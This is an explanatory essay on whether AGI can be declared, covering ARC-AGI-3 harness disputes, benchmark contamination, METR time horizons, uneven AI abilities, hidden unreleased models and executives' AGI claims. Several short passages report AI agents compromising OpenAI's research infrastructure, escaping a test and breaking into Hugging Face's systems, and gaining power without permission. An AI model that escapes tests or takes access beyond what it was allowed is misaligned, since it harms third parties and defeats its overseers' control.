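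With its reasoning preserved, Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it ran more than three times as fast and used about half as much text. It scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with only 62.7% at the highest setting in the standard harness. This suggests that Astra could already work out most of the games, but in the standard harness it lost track of what it had learned.

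Neither score is clearly the true one. The human players kept their memories between moves, so the second harness is closer to their conditions in that respect. After a similar dispute in July, Chollet said general settings were fair if every customer could use them and they hadn't been developed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games.

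The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats every model the same. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. It is not obvious why an AGI should have to, since people would probably do badly too if they forgot their reasoning between moves. This is the earlier disagreement about whether notes and other aids count as part of a system's intelligence, and in this case the choice of harness changes the score by 37 percentage points.

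Comparing scores from different harnesses also made Astra's improvement look bigger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous jump in two months.

The gap between harnesses remained at the end of the year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with OpenAI's features but 70.3% in the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. So whether the benchmark is saturated, with the best systems scoring too near the maximum to be told apart, depends on the harness.

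### Why a perfect score was never going to prove AGI

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It pointed out that it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports.

Failing this kind of test is more informative than passing it. If ordinary people can learn a game and an AI system can't, the system lacks at least one ability that people have. If the system can learn the game, it has that ability but may still lack others. Similarly, dangerously high blood pressure shows that someone is unwell, but normal blood pressure doesn't show that they are healthy.

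ARC Prize notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 always respond to an action in the same way and have fixed goals, whereas real situations are often unpredictable and open-ended. A person starting a new job, for instance, may have to decide what is worth doing, without being told when they have succeeded.

For these reasons Chollet prefers a criterion that doesn't depend on any single benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes his view that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". The ARC Prize Foundation keeps looking for such tasks and replaces its benchmark when it finds new ones.

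This approach is reasonable, but it can't lead to a clear announcement. One example is enough to show that a gap remains, but failing to find one might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough, so the researchers would have to decide when to stop looking.

The public also had reason to expect more from ARC-AGI-3. Semafor covered it under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When the foundation released its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A reader who took low scores as proof that AGI had not arrived might naturally have taken a perfect score as proof that it had.

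### Practising for the test

A high score is also less informative if the model's training data contained the benchmark's questions or close copies of them, which is known as contamination. The model can then give the right answers from memory.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks guard against this by keeping the questions used for official scores private, but a model can still learn what the questions are like. Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the second version of the benchmark, giving it the puzzles as grids of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the ARC-AGI colour code. It had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material, though Chollet and colleagues couldn't say whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

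A developer can go further and train a model specifically for the test. The technical report for *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for the grid puzzles. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, the model may have practised on something similar to almost every puzzle in the private set without seeing any of them. Chollet considers this kind of trained skill little evidence of an ability to reason.

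People can also put their own knowledge into the harness. Researchers at Duke University built one around Opus 4.6 after studying a few of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had reached 99% on the public games with models that did poorly on their own (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, because it can't tell how much of the work the designers did.

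The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and quite different from them, so that practice would be less useful. Astra therefore can't have scored 99.9% by memorising the public games. OpenAI may still have trained it on many games of the same general kind, and outsiders can't easily check because they don't know everything it was trained on.

### What the scores measure

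Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the quality it is named for. For example, a maths exam written in difficult English may partly measure reading, even if every question is about maths. The exam's name would then be misleading even though the score is accurate.

Validity is a problem for both the Turing test and ARC-AGI. The table above shows that a few lines of instructions about slang mattered more on the Turing test than the difference between GPT-4o and a 1960s chatbot. ARC-AGI scores at least measure problem-solving, but *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* argues that the original puzzles are a very specific type of problem. Each has one correct answer, which the solver finds by looking for the simplest rule that fits. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3, too, covers only part of human intelligence, the ability to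 adapt efficiently to new problems.

Some systems that nobody would call generally intelligent have done well on ARC-AGI tests. Chollet and colleagues describe a tiny network, thousands of times smaller than the leading chatbots, that scored 45% on the first version. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, where teams built programs specially to play the games, scored 72.56%. Astra scored lower in the standard harness, although the two were tested on different private games. A high score evidently doesn't require general intelligence, at least when people have designed the system for the task.

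Astra wasn't designed only for these games, so its score is better evidence of a general ability to learn. But if that ability had improved as much as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest, you would expect large gains on other broad tests too. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. The index could have missed a real improvement, but the two results can't both be good measures of how much more intelligent Astra is.

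Even the three versions of ARC-AGI can give very different results for the same model. In November 2026, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third, according to ARC Prize. Differences in the scoring rules explain some of the gap, but someone who saw only the first score would still greatly overestimate how well the model learns unfamiliar games.

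### Why nobody can check the test

People usually check whether a test works by trying it on known cases. A laboratory, for example, can try a pregnancy test on women it knows are pregnant and on women it knows are not. Nobody can do this for a test of AGI, because there is no machine that everyone agrees is AGI.

In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, the sociologist Harry Collins described a similar problem in physics, which he called the "experimenters' regress". Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, with large metal bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide whose detectors worked, they needed to know whether there were waves of that strength to detect, but they couldn't find that out without a working detector. Collins argued that experiments alone couldn't settle the matter, and that physicists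 decided partly by judging how plausible the claim was and how far they trusted the people making it.

The argument about Astra has the same structure. People who already think Astra is AGI can take its score as a sign that ARC-AGI-3 is a good test, while people who think it isn't can take the score as a sign that the test is too easy. Greg Brockman cited the result when he spoke of an AGI era, but the people who built the test said that the score wasn't enough.

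People are the one agreed example of general intelligence. ARC Prize calls them "our only proof point", and that is why it measures its games against them. But a test that works on people may not work on machines, because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also remember a client from one day to the next and notice when a meeting is going badly, so the exam doesn't need to test these things. A machine might pass the same exam and be unable to do them, so you could infer less from its pass.

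Researchers can still rule out bad tests. If ELIZA does as well as GPT-4o, or a tiny puzzle-solving network gets a respectable score, passing the test isn't enough on its own to show that a system is AGI. The regress also doesn't affect narrower claims. Anyone with access to the games and the model can check whether Astra learns the games in fewer actions than the median player, but it is difficult to establish from that result that Astra is AGI.

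### Moving the goalposts or learning about the test

Pamela McCorduck observed in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, that whenever someone got a computer to do something impressive, such as play good checkers, critics would say that this wasn't really thinking. People now call this the "AI effect", the habit of no longer regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Scott Aaronson made the same point more recently when he complained about a "neverending shell game".

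One explanation is bias. People may not want machines to count as intelligent, or may not want to admit that they were wrong, so they think less of a task once a machine has mastered it.

But people can also learn from a machine's success that a task needed less intelligence than they had thought. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he said he now realised that chess didn't require thought. He was right to change his standard after the event, because Deep Blue could search enormous numbers of positions but couldn't do anything except play chess.

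To tell these explanations apart, it helps to ask when the objection first appeared and whether anything besides the machine's success supports it. Long before a machine passed the Turing test, critics were saying it was too easy because people are easily fooled. The results for ELIZA and for GPT-4.5 without a character now support them. The warning about ARC-AGI-3 came at its launch, when the leading models were scoring below 1%, and the specialised competition programs have since shown it was justified. In both cases, bias isn't needed to explain why people didn't accept a pass as proof of AGI.

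Better evidence of bias is that people examine a test closely after a machine passes it, but often take a low score at face value. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the standard harness discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported 38.3% when it ran the model with its reasoning preserved. Anyone who considers 99.9% weak evidence of Astra's intelligence should also have doubted 7.8% as a measure of its predecessor's.

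Passing a test can still be evidence of AGI, even though no single pass is proof. Someone who believed in March 2026 that AI was far from learning new games as efficiently as people should have changed their mind by September. When one system passes many narrow tests of different abilities, the passes together are evidence of breadth, which is a large part of what AGI means.

The next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, may show more clearly whether the standard is rising. The foundation plans to launch it in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will focus on inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. If ordinary people find the tasks easy and AI systems can't do them, a gap between humans and AI will remain by the criterion Chollet set out in 2024. But if only unusually creative people can do the tasks, the foundation will be holding machines to a standard that most humans couldn't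 meet.

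## Why the change is gradual, uneven and partly hidden

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Five days later an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. Chemists could tell from the mix of isotopes that the dust came from a bomb and roughly when it had exploded. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, before the Soviet government had said anything.

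Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay on their site AI Snake Oil. An explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, and the bomb changed the war and world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to arrive without such a clear sign and to change the world gradually. Outsiders detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 even though the Soviet Union kept it secret, but they can't detect the arrival of AGI even though its makers have announced it.

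### Capability rises through a long series of models

The best-known continuous measure of AI capability is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It expresses the difficulty of the tasks an AI can manage as the time they take a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

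P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the chance is 50% when t equals h. If a model had a horizon of 8 hours and k were 1, it would have an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually works several times faster than a person would.

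METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of several models in January 2026. The last row below is a later estimate from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
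| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January estimates put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would multiply the horizon by about 17 in a year. Gradual progress can therefore be very fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

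Even so, the curve has the same problem as the heap of sand, since nothing on it marks the step that produced AGI. Choosing an exact threshold wouldn't help much, because the measurements are too imprecise to show when a model crossed it. Suppose everyone agreed that AGI arrives when a model has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Opus 4.5 may have reached that threshold in November 2025, since its interval extends to 12 hours. But the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so possibly neither model did.

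The intervals are so wide because the test has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. METR (2026) also found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

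Equal steps on the curve are also not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump on the chart might only mean that a model has passed through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

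METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Abilities improve at different times

The time horizon mostly covers tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model that can do a day's programming might manage only minutes of some other kind of work.

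Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the term to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick, and describes an Anthropic model that ran a small shop for the company's staff. The model sometimes made up its payment address, so customers couldn't pay it, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should measure the unevenness itself.

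Some of the unevenness comes from how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the successful ones. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. METR's November tests included work of this kind, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their progress on checkable tasks was still exponential.

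The same thing happens within one occupation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's AI agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A researcher who does the first kind of work might reasonably disagree with one who does the second about how close AI is to replacing them.

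Critics think the METR chart gives a misleading impression of real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every task, that none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and that very few penalise mistakes. He concludes that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data from inside companies. Naam estimates that AI could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, whereas extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer.

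Part of that gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows it might be up to ten times faster. That doesn't explain the whole 33-fold gap, so Naam is probably right that real work is harder for AI than the benchmark suggests. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI's own work also shows improvement. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%.

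Narayanan and Kapoor think this unevenness explains why people disagree about whether they have seen AGI. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, some commentators thought it was obviously AGI and others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the commentators were thinking about different fields, and that the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies enormously from field to field.

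### The strongest models are not public

So far the evidence has come mainly from models that people outside the companies can use, but developers also have newer ones. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR encountered there. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October.

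The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with its Mythos model. That argument no longer works once the unreleased models are included. People outside the company were reasoning reasonably from the evidence they had, but they lacked the most recent part of it.

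Even METR's report shows outsiders little of the change. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

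That is a sensible reason for secrecy if acceleration is dangerous. It also means that a company has more reason to withhold evidence of a major advance when that evidence is stronger. If a company did build AGI by some agreed definition, its arrival would have at least two possible dates: when the model finished training and, perhaps months later, when the public could try it.

### Economic effects come later

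A general-purpose technology changes the economy only as people find uses for it, learn to work with it and reorganise their businesses around it. Economists call this diffusion. Diffusion took decades for electricity and computers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* made a similar point in May 2026, when a new METR record caused excitement online but gave companies little reason to hand over important work.

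Statistics for a whole economy are a poor way to date a single invention such as AGI. This includes the most obvious one, labour productivity, which is the amount an economy produces per hour of work.

American productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026, for example, could neither confirm nor refute Greg Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Astra came out in September, so it could have affected only the last few weeks of the quarter. Even a large effect on some jobs would be hard to see in an average for the whole economy. If AI halved the time needed for tasks that take up 2% of all working hours, output per hour would rise by only about 1%, and ordinary changes in hiring and demand can easily move it that much.

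A rise in productivity wouldn't show when AGI arrived either. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but that was decades after businesses began using computers.

Diffusion isn't always slow, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that in mid-August its median researcher was using AI agents that would cost an outside customer more than $600 a day. By October the figure was $2,400. Business Standard (2026) reported that Sam Altman said in December that startups were doing in a weekend or an afternoon what would once have felt like years of work. Altman sells the product and offered no measurements, but small software companies can plausibly adopt AI much faster than hospitals. The economic effects of AI may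 therefore be as uneven as its abilities.

### Whether a declaration should change anything

Slow diffusion is the first premise of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AGI is not a milestone*. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI would be "not an actionable event", whatever definition it used, meaning that businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to do anything differently.

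Their second premise is that no country gains a lasting advantage by building AGI first. Hundreds of thousands of specialists work in AI, mostly in private companies, so knowledge spreads quickly. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and considered that lead unimportant. The premise seems right about economic growth over decades, but less so about particular dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes how US security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption in late 2026, after recent advances in code-breaking. If one country could break common encryption six months before any other, that lead would matter a lot.

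The third premise separates capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to affect. On this view, people can keep a very capable system under supervision. The events of 2026 weakened this premise. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents gained that power through their capability, without anyone deciding to give it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI then regained control. It shut down the service that the agents were using, added restrictions, and paused some of its training for two weeks. But the distinction between capability and power is less secure if a capable system can sometimes gain power without permission.

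The fourth premise is that whether a system transforms the world depends on how people use it after its release. A definition based on economic effects, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, describes the world as much as the machine. Nobody can test in a laboratory whether a system meets that definition, and people could judge it only in retrospect. Brockman partly conceded this in September when he suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI.

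In 2026 people took drastic action because of what AI could do, but for reasons more specific than the arrival of AGI. On 7 August, a month before Brockman's remarks, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It restricted the model to more secure research environments, and within a week the computing power for models of Astra's class had fallen by 59%. Calling Astra AGI would not have helped OpenAI make that decision. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend that governments choose concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

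So the argument has held up fairly well for systems that people can examine, but is weaker for those they can't. If a company with a good record announced that it had an unreleased model far beyond anything public, a government would be foolish to do nothing, even if "AGI" were badly defined. A declaration also has consequences when a contract or a law depends on it.

### Why there may be no fire alarm

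Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, made a different argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room and then let smoke in. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

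The students could already see the smoke without a fire alarm. On Yudkowsky's account, an alarm not only warns people of a fire but also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He argued that there would be no equivalent signal for AGI, after which people could all agree that it was close and act on it without embarrassment.

The arrival of artificial general intelligence is hard to recognise partly because even the people closest to an invention often misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Another reason is that people would keep explaining away each new achievement and waiting for a clearer sign that never came.

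By the autumn of 2026, alarm about AI had become respectable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In polls, many people also said they were worried.

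This counts against the part of Yudkowsky's argument about embarrassment. He seems to have underestimated how far people could overcome it without a shared signal. The actors in the smoke experiment had instructions to stay in their seats, but in 2026 some of the best-informed people reacted openly, which made it easier for others to do the same.

The claim that no single alarm would alert everyone at once looks more accurate. Concern grew over months, through hacking incidents, new models and company reports. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang and President Trump rejected the call to slow down. So even the people with the most influence over AI had not agreed that there was an emergency. People could also be alarmed without believing that AGI had arrived. They could think an AI system was dangerous because it broke into computers, without thinking it was as general as a person.

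### How a sudden change could happen

The best argument for a sharp change is that AI could take over AI research. Better AI would then build better AI faster, which is called recursive self-improvement. Suppose the next doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months and each doubling makes research twice as fast. The doublings after that would take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, so in theory infinitely many would fit into two years. Some resource would run out first, but AI might still go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, and few people would then care exactly where the threshold for AGI was.

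But research may also get harder. If each doubling of ability makes the next one twice as difficult, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes 12 months. Progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, which includes getting enough computing power and data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks like these to prevent a runaway process. They admit that they could be wrong and want an early warning system for such a process, but they note that AGI could exist without self-improvement, or the other way round.

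The strongest evidence for acceleration is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

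Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its earlier scores may have been too low. The index METR used also favours tasks that are easy to check, which AI is best at. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had answered quickly and an individual's speed isn't the same as the company's.

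AI agents have also done poorly on some real research. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that volunteers had worked on for two years. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5% with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so they were better value at that budget. Both models are now out of date, but according to OpenAI's reports from the autumn, people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

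So far, AI seems to be speeding up research considerably without running it. If AI started running research inside a company, outsiders would probably notice only later, when new models began arriving faster and improving more each time.

Anthropic has already shown how unclear this could be. It has an early-warning threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, which Naam describes as a doubling of the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that the effect was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company called it plausible in the private version of its report that the overall effect exceeded that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, reading her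 colleagues' work in November, thought Anthropic had crossed it by then, but she didn't give a date.

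## Who has declared AGI, and how each claim was received

Most people can't inspect an unreleased model, so they hear about AGI largely from the heads of companies that build or supply AI. Since late 2024, these executives have variously said that AGI is close, that it is already here, and that it is not worth talking about, and Sam Altman has said all three.

### Sam Altman from 2024 to early 2026

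In December 2024 Altman said at the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI would arrive "sooner than most people in the world think and it will matter much less". He expected the world to carry on mostly as before. Alex Heath reported for The Verge that OpenAI had promised less than two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity".

A month later he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Readers had no single traditional understanding of AGI to check this against. Futurism wrote that the claim fitted perfectly with OpenAI's business, which depended on getting ever more money and computing power.

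In a Bloomberg interview that month, Altman said you could find people who would call any of OpenAI's five levels of progress AGI. He preferred the levels to asking whether a system was AGI. But he also said a new OpenAI model had scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, where 85% counted as a pass. PYMNTS headlined its report "OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold".

By 20 January, rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI had spread so widely that Altman denied them. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote, and he told fans to cut their expectations by "100x" (Fortune, 2025).

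In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it described as having PhD-level intelligence, and critics mocked the description. When CNBC asked Altman about GPT-5 and AGI, in an interview republished by Newsio (2025), he said AGI was "not a super useful term". Fortune found this striking because AGI was in OpenAI's founding mission and had helped it raise billions. Altman had a point, since the term is vague, but the timing of his remark was also convenient.

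Later that year he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", and said of the term, "we never defined that", according to Windows Central. However, OpenAI's Charter has defined AGI since 2018.

Sam Altman told Forbes in early 2026, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, an unsigned digest, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he didn't think they were "anywhere close", and that Altman explained he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one".

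Both companies had money at stake. Forbes India's *Sam Altman* says OpenAI was reportedly seeking another $100 billion from investors, although Altman had no direct stake in the company. Under a contract the two companies have since changed, Microsoft stood to lose its share of OpenAI's revenue if AGI arrived. In February Altman settled on calling AGI "pretty close", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

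### Jensen Huang and the billion-dollar company

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang whether AGI was 5, 10, 15 or 20 years away. Fridman defined AGI as an AI system that could "essentially do your job", meaning start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. He admitted that this was perhaps a "ridiculous definition".

"I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

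"You said a billion," Huang then explained to Fridman, "and you didn't say forever" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). He imagined an AI agent making a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use before the business folded. He called this "possible" but did not name an agent that had done it. He later put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

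Huang's job is building Nvidia, which by his own account the agents couldn't do. They would meet only the part of Fridman's definition about reaching a billion dollars, and only if one of them got lucky. Making money by luck wouldn't show that an agent understood business.

Huang also said that Nvidia would employ more software engineers in future, so he evidently didn't mean AGI as the Charter defines it, which would outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023 he had used another definition, software that passes tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and had expected it within five years, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot* (2026).

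The press was unconvinced. Hayden Field, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'*, wrote that Huang "seemed to slightly walk back the claim". TechRadar's headline followed *'I think we've achieved AGI'* with "er Jensen… I don't think we have". Financial Express mentioned that Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, which gives Huang an obvious interest in people believing that the chips produce something extraordinary.

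Earlier in the conversation, Huang said he used his keynote speeches for "shaping the belief system" of Nvidia's partners, so that by the time a product was ready they would wonder what had taken him so long. He was talking about products, but the same partners hear what he says about AGI.

### From the singularity to a "marketing term"

In April, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had "line of sight" to AGI with text-based models (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Altman went further in July, saying on another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Mint, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*).

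The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and improve too fast for people to predict or control. You would expect it to come after AGI, or at least no earlier. Altman spoke days after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Huang had recently dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*.

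On 26 August TIME published Heath's interviews with OpenAI's leaders. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that Altman again spoke of AGI as a future event, telling TIME he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. He also expected Astra, then unreleased, to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing".

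This forecast has a deadline, so it is more definite than most of what Altman has said on the subject. But OpenAI would judge its own system by a standard of its choosing, and outsiders couldn't examine it.

Six days later, on 1 September, Heath's new podcast, Sources, released another interview with Altman. Asked how he was feeling about AGI, Altman said, "At best it's a very poorly defined term." He added that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Two days later, OpenAI's president used the term AGI at a product launch.

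### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. The company trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) in Texas, in its largest training run so far. According to Axios, the run was also the first in which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. A limited set of organisations got access first and paying customers had to wait a few days, so most people who read Brockman's remarks that day couldn't try the model.

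OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the most intelligent in the world and the best aligned with human intentions. It reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score from OpenAI's own setup. Scores on practical work were lower. Business Standard reports that Astra got 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. It got 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks.

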